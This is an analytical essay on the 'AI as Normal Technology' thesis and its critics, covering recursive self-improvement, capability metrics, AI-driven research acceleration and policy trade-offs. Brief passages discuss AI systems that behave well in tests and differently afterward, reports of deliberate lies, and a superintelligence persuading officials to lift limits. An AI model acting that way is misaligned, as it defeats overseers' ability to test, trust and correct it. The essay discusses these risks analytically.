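In 2021 Kokotajlo, an opponent of the normal technology view, wrote *What 2026 looks like*, an essay about the next five years of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even about the direction. Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them. They conclude that AI's social effects three to five years from now are "anyone's guess", even if nobody develops any new capabilities. Policymakers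 therefore have to be ready to respond to harms they did not foresee, which is why *AI as Normal Technology* emphasizes resilience.

This conclusion is in some tension with the essay's forecast that AI's downsides will probably mirror those of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they are predicting the causes of harm, such as companies' pursuit of profit, and leaving the details open. That answer would cover AI companions, which companies sell. But if AI's effects are as hard to predict as Narayanan and Kapoor say, they cannot be very confident that the worst effects will stay within the range of past experience.

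### Catastrophic misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor do play down one danger. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system so much power. A company would first try it on less important tasks, where it would fail if it took its instructions too literally or lacked common sense. The argument is persuasive when a system's faults are visible and the company tests carefully.

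This argument is less persuasive for a system that behaves well during tests and differently afterwards. Prospect quotes an interview in which Kokotajlo says that researchers are already catching AI systems in what look like deliberate lies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deception is an important problem, but regard it as an engineering one that developers can work on before and after release. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues object to labeling some risks "speculative" and then giving them a lower priority.

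## Does "normal" mean that AI research will be slow?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects on the economy and society will be slow, not that AI research will be. In a passage of their essay that the AI Futures Project quotes, they say the effects would be slow "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

Faster research shortens only one of several delays. Suppose researchers need five years to invent a method, and companies, users and lawmakers then need thirty years to turn it into products and adapt to them. If researchers cut their five years to a week, the whole process still takes about thirty years. These numbers are only an illustration, but Narayanan gave O'Reilly a more concrete example. Software companies now sell one program to thousands of clients, who adjust their work to fit it. If a single prompt could produce complex business software, developers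 would instead work with each client to generate a program that fits the client's needs. Narayanan expects that change to take decades and to have "little to do with the rate of AI capability improvement".

The sum works only if faster research does not also shorten the other delays. Most of the serious objections concern this assumption.

### The reaction to GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a leap in capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after its release. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that readers won over by the disappointment had possibly not understood the thesis. The thesis does not assume that capabilities will "hit a wall", so a weak release does not support it. By the same reasoning, they wrote, a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of it. They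 also asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one update to one product changed their view of where AI was heading.

Narayanan and Kapoor counted GPT-5 as a success. Sam Altman had sometimes said that OpenAI was aiming for usability, though constant hype undercut the message. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI companies are reluctantly accepting that they may have to build useful products and help customers adopt them. OpenAI's "Forward Deployed Engineers", for example, work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. A company might do this because it no longer expects superintelligence to make such work unnecessary, or because it needs the income in the meantime.

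Their advice about breakthroughs is sound in most cases. A model with higher test scores doesn't make drug trials any shorter. But a method that let researchers establish a drug's safety with a tenth of the trials would directly shorten one of the delays, and readers would be right to count it as evidence against the thesis.

### Crowding around popular ideas

The misreading is easy to make because Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that research has speed limits. They called the first part of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay "The Speed of Progress", and in the caption to its opening diagram they describe "speed limits at each stage", including the invention of new methods. They also discuss the speed of progress in methods, though they say it is not directly relevant to AI's impact.

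The number of AI papers has been taking less than two years to double, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more papers need not mean more progress. They suggest looking at how often new central ideas replace old ones. For decades, researchers neglected neural networks, the technique behind today's leading systems. The transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, has now dominated for most of a decade despite well-known limitations. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining influence in fields that publish more papers. One plausible reason is that researchers can't read so many papers, so they fall back on well-known work.

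AI could make the crowding worse. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes later work by Evans and other co-authors on scientists who use AI. These scientists tend to write papers that are cited more and to be promoted sooner, but their research covers a smaller set of popular questions. These are correlations, and popular subjects may simply attract people who use AI.

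But crowding can also help a field move quickly. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of AI research, treats the field as a challenge to the belief that science needs researchers who are free to explore. Benchmarks reward a narrow kind of progress, but they let researchers see at once whether a change has worked. This would help explain why AI systems improved so much while one design dominated, an improvement that a count of new central ideas does not measure.

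Narayanan has since put more weight on the direction of research. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a position paper he co-wrote with Lotfi, Iranmanesh and others, argues that ideas unsuited to benchmarks have no place in the field where they can survive. In its view, this does the most harm to research on whether AI can be aligned, interpretable and safe. A field could neglect those questions and still produce more capable models every few months.

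If the crowding argument failed completely, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose one reason for thinking that recursive self-improvement is far off, namely their suggestion in the guide that AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms. They could still argue that adoption takes decades, that AI helps or harms people when someone deploys it, and that institutions can intervene at that point, because none of these claims depends on how researchers choose their ideas.

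Narayanan and Kapoor could not easily give up their claim that nobody will build strong AGI in a laboratory without feedback from the real world. They have already agreed that the world would not be normal if someone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, so their thesis depends on at least one limit on research.

Research speed also matters for security, where attackers need not wait for organisations to adapt. In a reply to Thompson in their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing models before release could help if it gives defenders more time to prepare. Defenders would have less time if new capabilities arrived faster.

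### Recursive self-improvement

Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, calls recursive self-improvement "our key point of disagreement" and complains that the essay treats it as a side issue. His group expected AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. They think the resulting models would be capable enough to overturn any argument about what AI cannot do.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automation would probably take over AI research gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander replied that his group's forecasts contain no sudden jumps either. He wrote that the face of Mount Everest is also continuous, but you wouldn't want to ski down it. He is right that a gradual process can still be very fast.

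In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they said little about self-improvement because external limits would keep it from leading to superintelligence. One such limit is that new medical treatments often need trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. Another is that chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster. Narayanan expands on the argument in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology). He distinguishes recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and says that none of these implies any of the others. He accepts that companies can achieve some form of recursive self-improvement in the lab but denies that this would suddenly put people out of work.

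Alexander doubts that the bottlenecks are as external as they look. Self-driving cars took decades to learn what teenagers learn in a few months, and some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. He concludes that the cars learned slowly because their software needed too much data, which better designs could fix. This is a good reply about driving, although teenagers also bring years of experience of seeing and moving to their first lesson. It is weaker for medicine, where even a system that learns a great deal from each patient must wait five years to observe a drug's five-year effects.

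He also points out that the loop would run inside AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their newest models, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay it. He adds that a company with superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. In that case the AI would get past an external limit by persuading people to lift it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, but that prediction would not cover an official persuaded that looser rules were a good idea.

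### A concession in a footnote

In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". This fits poorly with their claim that the speed of research is not directly relevant.

Suppose someone is 90% confident in the thesis if self-improvement never happens and 75% confident if it does. They can consistently say that the thesis would probably survive self-improvement, but the 15-point drop means that research progress matters to their forecast. The concession is therefore compatible with the guide's claim that the framework applies even to self-improving AI, but not with the advice that no breakthrough should make anyone more sceptical of the thesis, because recursive self-improvement would be a breakthrough.

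Narayanan and Kapoor don't explain why their confidence would fall. They may think that self-improving AI could weaken the external limits, as Alexander expects. Or they may mean that the arrival of such AI would show them to be poor judges of AI, since they wrote in the guide that the field is "nowhere close" to it. Only the first explanation would damage their argument about delays.

Narayanan's wording has become more cautious. In 2025 he told O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to the historical patterns. In the 2026 keynote, he called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. The newer wording fits the footnote better and makes evidence about automated research relevant to the thesis.

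### How fast capabilities have improved

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch gives scores of 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The score therefore rose by about 16 points a year between the two models. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Its later figure of 14 points a year since September 2024 suggests that the pace has been fairly steady since then.

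METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon has doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, or grown roughly tenfold a year. METR's original estimate was a doubling every 7 months, or roughly threefold growth a year.

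METR's tasks have since become too easy to show how far the trend continues. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which would be far too low for many jobs. Narayanan reported in his keynote that accuracy rose sharply over about two years of model releases, while reliability, which includes doing the same task correctly every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

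The normal technology thesis allows for rapid progress, so these figures do not refute it. But anyone who accepted it because they believed AI progress was slowing now has to defend it with a different argument.

### How much AI research AI does

*OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), from the news site Infobae, summarises figures that OpenAI published about its own research on 18 November 2026. Its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that part of the gain may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over. The agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models.

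Use inside OpenAI has grown even faster. In October each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. This supports Alexander's point that AI companies adopt their own tools quickly.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a similar change. It says that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

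METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed outside estimate of the effect on progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees while the company was preparing to go public. Salvaggio says in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic commissioned the report. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says it received free use of Anthropic's models and no payment.

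METR estimates that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of measuring give different estimates.

| What the estimate covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without those models | 1.7 times |
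| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across alternative analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

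Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could show competitors how to go faster.

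The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He concedes that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone, apart from one jump with Mythos. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. If METR is right, the crowding argument looks weaker, though this has no bearing on how long hospitals or courts take to adapt.

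### Evidence against a self-sustaining loop

People still do much of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that their research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, and at Anthropic it would have to include the researchers.

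In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Models were improving only about twice as fast, so even if the estimates were accurate, much of the company's work must still be limiting progress. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same pattern in software engineering, where a large increase in coding speed leads to a much smaller increase in finished software.

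Academic evidence for a loop is limited too. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the research, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies don't establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". In a November preprint, for example, an open model edited some of its own weights and raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). But every session started again from the original weights, so no gain built on an earlier one. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or broke themselves.

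Open-ended research is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle anything, but they fit Narayanan's view that AI is much better at work whose results a computer can check than at work that requires judgement and creativity.

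In his keynote, Narayanan described two extremes that people might call recursive self-improvement. At one end, a model suggests many small changes and a program keeps those that raise the score, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. OpenAI's experience falls between the two. Its researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, its coding assistant. One said their main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, and some complained that agents lack "research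 taste". But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

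## Is "normal" the right word once it is understood?

Several critics understand what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal" and still think it is the wrong word. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, writing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" because they doubted that the shorter title would show readers they were arguing against the belief that AI is an exception to the way technologies usually affect society.

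That belief still has powerful supporters. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such terms distort people's understanding of computer systems and misdirect their concern. That argument supports looking for a plainer word, but it also applies to "normal", which many people take as a hint about how worried to be.

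The alternative title, "AI as Technology," helps separate objections to the word "normal" from objections to the thesis, because only objections to the thesis would still apply under that title.

### A future too strange for the word

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation for the magazine Asterisk, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan about his idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Some readers took him to expect that chief executives will eventually be able to hand most of their big decisions to AI, and they asked how anyone could call that normal.

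They argue that earlier machines mostly took over manual work and simple, repetitive tasks, and people moved to jobs that required more thought. If machines take over the thinking as well, it is unclear what work people would move to next. A system able to run a company like Apple might also start a serious debate, as the dynamo never did, about whether it was conscious and had rights. The political scientist Yascha Mounk went further and told Narayanan that even electricity seems abnormal.

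Mounk's remark is the easier one to answer. If electricity was abnormal, AI can be abnormal in the same way, and the essay would have to drop the word "normal" but none of its comparisons.

The difference between replacing muscle and replacing judgement matters more. One reply is that executives could rely on many AI tools, each good at one kind of decision, without any one system thinking like a person. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move into supervising AI, and they distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. But an executive who approves whatever the system recommends controls it in name only. The distinction protects people only if executives can reject bad advice and sometimes do, and a new title would not make that more likely.

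### A machine that is hard to understand

Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), says he is "deeply sympathetic" to the thesis. He recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet it has 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. But Zuckerman worries about the word "normal", because it implies that AI behaves in understandable ways, like the technologies people already know.

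His example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. For about a day in May 2025, it answered most questions, even ones about the weather, with debunked claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. When the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked Grok why, it gave her what it presented as its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company sends with each question. This text included an instruction to accept the claims as real. Zuckerman thinks it plausible either that an engineer made a mistake while trying to align Grok with Musk's politics or that Grok made up an explanation that sounded right.

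Zuckerman learned to program more than 40 years ago. When a program went wrong, the mistake was his, and he could find it by checking his logic. A large language model reproduces patterns from billions of documents, and companies try to correct its unwanted behavior by adding more instructions.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that technologies have unpredictable effects on society, but this is slightly different from the worry that a technology's own behavior is unpredictable. Nobody foresaw what cars would do to cities, but drivers knew which way a car would go when they turned the wheel. The steam engine is a closer precedent, because people used it for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of how much work heat can do, in 1824. Even without that theory, operators could tell from experience what an engine would do the next day.

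Zuckerman's objection is therefore about more than the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but people find it harder to set limits on a machine when they can't anticipate how it will fail. Some limits still work, such as denying a chatbot access to a bank account, which stops it from emptying the account whatever the reason for its behaviour. Such limits help much less when the harm is in the conversation itself, as it was with Grok.

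### Progress and power

Audrey Watters shares Narayanan and Kapoor's low opinion of predictions that a superintelligence will destroy humanity. In her November 2026 talk, she says that people who make these predictions exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she thinks that calling AI "normal" also encourages people to surrender, because if AI is simply the latest in a long line of technologies, its spread looks like progress, which seems to happen without anyone choosing it.

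She draws on *Forces of Production*, David Noble's history of the automation of American industry after the Second World War. Noble argues that scientists and engineers are not neutral agents of progress, because they have to satisfy the companies and government agencies that make their work possible. His main case is machine tools. One way to automate them was to record a skilled machinist's movements and play them back. Industry instead adopted a method that the Air Force had paid to develop, in which programmers wrote the instructions. This helped managers take control of the work from machinists. Anyone who calls the result ordinary progress overlooks the fact that industry chose it over an alternative.

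Watters also asks what changed between *AI Snake Oil* and the essay, and suggests that society may have become used to the industry's deceptions. More likely, the book was always about more than fraud. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed the pair's work for Jotwell in June 2026, finds it scathing about software that predicts people's behaviour but "surprisingly bullish" about generative AI.

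Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong reply on inevitability because they reject technological determinism. In the guide, they add that human and political choices could produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a weaker answer to the criticism about power. People can believe that institutions shape technology and still say little about who controls the institutions. Ohm, who admires the essay, similarly wanted more about how AI will strengthen companies and politicians who are already too powerful. He also thinks the book's anger fades in the later essays, which propose milder measures such as research funding, early warning systems and more competition. Narayanan and Kapoor already count inequality and mass surveillance among the risks that matter most, so the gap is mainly in their remedies. Changing the title to "AI as Technology" would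 not satisfy Watters either, because the new title would still leave out who decides.

### Adoption without permission

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project call AI "profoundly abnormal" because of how it spreads. "AI as Normal Technology" cites software that predicts sepsis or crime as evidence of slow adoption. A hospital that wants such a tool has to hold meetings, pay the supplier, connect the tool to its computers and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can consult a chatbot just by typing a question. Chatbots are so general, and in some ways so like people, that users can consult them as a lawyer consults a paralegal. Alexander notes that users often do so against company policy.

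Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this matches his own experience as a doctor. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used it at least several times a week. He also mentions reports that the Trump administration may have used a chatbot to set its April 2025 tariffs, since popular models produced the same method when people asked them. The government denies this.

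Alexander thinks the boldest users and companies will set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. His example is also Grok. In July 2025, after an untested update, it called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, and then millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures are little guide to how much people use AI or what for. The medical survey they cite found that far fewer doctors consulted a chatbot about a diagnosis at about the same time, so the two surveys must have used different questions or sampled different kinds of doctors. The essay also notes that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Alexander answers that hours are a poor measure, because the average person spends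 only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a single chatbot session would have been enough to work out the tariffs.

They also dismiss a popular chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are not much use until other people join, and Netflix began with few titles and required a subscription. ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Threads, a social network that started with help from Instagram's user base, grew at least as fast at first but became "something of a dud".

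More recent observers agree with them about ordinary users. In a November 2026 talk to historians, published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), Lee Vinsel says people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". He had just taken a few weeks off for his wedding, during which he could easily have avoided thinking about AI at all. He still expects a revolution, but says it could take a century.

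These are impressions, and even good data on average users would not address much of Alexander's argument. He thinks the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. He points out that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out military AI.

A better reply is that institutions can deal with unofficial use too. Some lawyers who had not disclosed their use of ChatGPT cited cases that did not exist and had to admit where the citations came from. Malpractice law applies to doctors whether or not their hospital approved a chatbot they used. However, these checks depend on somebody noticing the mistake, usually after the harm.

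Alexander's point about generality also weakens part of the normal technology thesis, because nobody has to develop a separate product for a task that a chatbot can do as soon as a user describes it. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept a slight speed-up, so their disagreement with Alexander is about its size and has no bearing on the title.

### A useful misunderstanding

Ohm thinks people will misread the label and that this "constructive misinterpretation" will do some good. Readers who wonder how anyone could call generative AI normal will find that Narayanan and Kapoor mean normal compared with the most extraordinary claims about AI. Ohm expects the phrase to catch on, as "Code is Law" and "Surveillance Capitalism" did.

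Ohm also likes that many different people can use the label. Scholars who study racial bias in AI, people on college campuses who refuse to use AI, and state legislators who want to keep their power to regulate it can all say that society should deal with AI through ordinary politics. Most importantly for Ohm, the label puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the coming decades will be unlike anything in the history of technology. He accepts that they may be right, but he doesn't expect them to be.

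The misunderstanding helps only readers who then ask what the phrase means. Many did not, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor had to write the guide. The breadth that Ohm admires also has a drawback, because people who agree on the slogan may want opposite policies. His point about the burden of proof is sound as a starting assumption, but Alexander has offered evidence about adoption, and calling AI normal does not rebut that evidence.

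Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the word. They gave their June 2026 essay on software engineers the subtitle "Coding agents as normal technology".

### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell would replace "normal" with "social". In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, based on a 2025 keynote, he says the debate misses how strange AI already is. He quotes the columnist Ezra Klein, who is taken aback by how quickly people have begun to treat AI's presence as normal. He also quotes Ben Recht, who calls "snake oil" and "normal technology" two "ridiculous extremes".

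Farrell developed his alternative with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. They compare large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon had described as processing information that no individual could handle. A baker who knows the price of flour does not need to know the state of every wheat field, because the market has condensed that knowledge into the price. A bureaucracy condenses people's circumstances into categories, and a language model similarly condenses an enormous body of writing. Markets and bureaucracies bring large benefits, but they can also do people great harm without anyone intending it, and Farrell wants social scientists to look for similar effects from AI.

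Farrell also explains slow adoption differently from Narayanan and Kapoor, who mostly describe obstacles such as learning curves, safety and outdated institutions. He says adoption is slow because it can require profound social change, and people fight over which changes to make and who should benefit. Power is central to his explanation, and Watters and Ohm find that focus missing from Narayanan and Kapoor's.

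William Cullerne Bown objected that a market produces a single number and an election picks a winner, while a language model does neither. Farrell replied that bureaucracies create classification systems that people can use for many tasks, as they can with language models. The comparison seems weaker for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as summarising what people have written. "Social technology" could also mislead readers, since many would think of social media. But unlike "normal", it indicates what to compare AI with and what to look for.

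Farrell disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what to study. He thinks his view is much easier to reach from their essay than from *AI 2027*, but he insists that it is not halfway between the two. His objection is about substance, as are Watters's objection about power and Alexander's about unofficial use. Mounk objects to the wording. Zuckerman's objection and the one about machines that take over judgement start with the word "normal", but both lead to the question of whether people can control systems that they don't fully understand or have come to depend on.

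## How can one sentence describe, predict and prescribe?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor offer "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. Written out separately, the three statements are roughly these:

- AI today is a tool that people control.
- AI will still be a tool that people control for the foreseeable future.
- People should treat AI as a tool and keep control of it by ordinary means.

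None of these statements follows from the other two. Each needs its own evidence, and people can accept one and reject the rest.

### Taking the statements apart

The description depends on how AI systems behave now and what the people who run them can do about it. When Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, xAI took it offline, so the company had enough control to stop the system. But it had less control than a driver has over a car, because it evidently did not foresee what its update would do. Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project can accept most of the description. They think auditing, monitoring and similar methods suit the early stages of AI, while systems are close to human level. They reject the prediction because they doubt that AI will stay near that level.

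The prediction needs evidence that the limits on AI will hold as it improves. Narayanan and Kapoor call their prediction the "median outcome" and give no probabilities. A median forecast leaves plenty of room for other outcomes, so someone can accept it and still want strong precautions, just as a household that probably won't have a fire this year still has good reason to buy insurance. Thompson, for example, accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but supports restrictions on what AI companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write in the guide that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can accept one set without the other.

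Someone could also accept the prediction but doubt the description. They might think that companies now release chatbots too carelessly for anyone to control them properly, but expect this to improve, as internet security did.

The prescription needs evidence about what different policies would do and a judgement about which results matter most. A person could expect superintelligence and still accept the prescription, for example because they fear that a government would misuse the power to ban AI models. The Substack writer oliviahelens comes fairly close to accepting everything except the word "normal". oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, and allows that their policies may be correct. But oliviahelens cares more about whether AI will transform what it means to be human, and thinks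 it might do so more than any earlier technology.

Narayanan separates the prediction from the prescription in his World Bank slides. He answers the question of how soon AI's transformative effects will come with "Over decades", and the question of what policymakers should do with "Improve resilience, promote diffusion".

### "And should"

Elsewhere, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", which combines a claim that control is possible with a recommendation that we keep it. Hardly anyone in this debate thinks control is undesirable, so the disagreement is about whether it is possible, and especially about their further claim that it requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

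"Can" also does not imply "will". A company that could supervise an AI system may decide not to because supervision costs money. Advice to stay in control makes sense only if people can follow it, so evidence against "can" would also undermine "should". Wanting to stay in control, however, is not evidence that people can.

The guide's statement that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external also contains two claims, that many limits already lie outside AI systems, as the length of a drug trial does, and that people ought to put limits there. If a company ought to keep an AI agent out of its payroll system but has not done so, the agent faces no limit there. The parenthesis makes it hard to tell how many of the limits are already in place.

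The combination matters most in a passage on experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will probably have to experiment on people and organisations to get far beyond existing human knowledge in areas such as drugs and economic policy. They write that societies "probably will not (and should not) allow the rapid scaling of experiments". "Probably will not" is a forecast of what governments and the public will tolerate, while "should not" is a moral judgement based on the harm that experiments can do.

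"AI as Normal Technology" uses this sentence to argue that there are hard limits on how fast AI can acquire knowledge, but the sentence supports that claim only as a forecast. The moral judgement would support the forecast if societies reliably refused what they ought to refuse, but the history of coal mining suggests that they don't. The forecast is plausible for medicine, because regulators control drug trials, but much less plausible for consumer software. Alexander and his colleagues point out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a company can change how a chatbot answers all its users without asking anyone's permission.

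### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality slip from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Facts alone do not settle what anyone should do. If a bridge is too weak to carry a lorry, the driver should turn back, but only because the driver wants to avoid a crash. Such aims are often too obvious to mention, but in an argument about policy they may be exactly what people disagree about.

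Narayanan and Kapoor get from "is" to "ought" mainly by comparing two possible mistakes. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would do great damage if AI turns out to be normal, while resilience is useful even if no one knows what AI will become. Their main example of a drastic measure is nonproliferation, or restricting who can build or obtain capable models. The table shows what they say about each policy in each possible world.

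| | AI is normal technology | AI becomes a superintelligence that may escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Does damage: a few companies gain power, people lose freedoms, and society depends on a single defence | Might help to contain it |
| Resilience | Helps | Mixed: early warnings and incident reports help, but open models could make control harder |

The choice would be easy if resilience dominated nonproliferation, which is decision theorists' term for doing at least as well in both columns. But the right-hand column is less favourable to resilience than the slogan suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor count support for open-source AI as a resilience measure, because it increases competition and makes AI available to defenders. They also admit that it could help to unleash an uncontrollable superintelligence. Resilience dominates doing nothing only if it leaves out such measures,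 and even then it does not clearly dominate nonproliferation.

The usual way to choose in such cases is to weight the outcome in each world by that world's probability. Let p be the probability that an uncontrollable superintelligence is coming. Suppose nonproliferation would prevent harm B if it is coming and cause harm C if it is not. Nonproliferation is then worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. If B is 99 times C, this is true whenever p is above 1%.

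Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to make this calculation. They say that well-founded probabilities come either from similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker, and that neither exists for AI catastrophe. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious difficulty because, in the example, estimates of 0.1% and 10% support opposite policies. But policymakers still have to choose. Someone who chooses resilience alone is in effect betting that p is low, or thinks something outside the calculation matters more.

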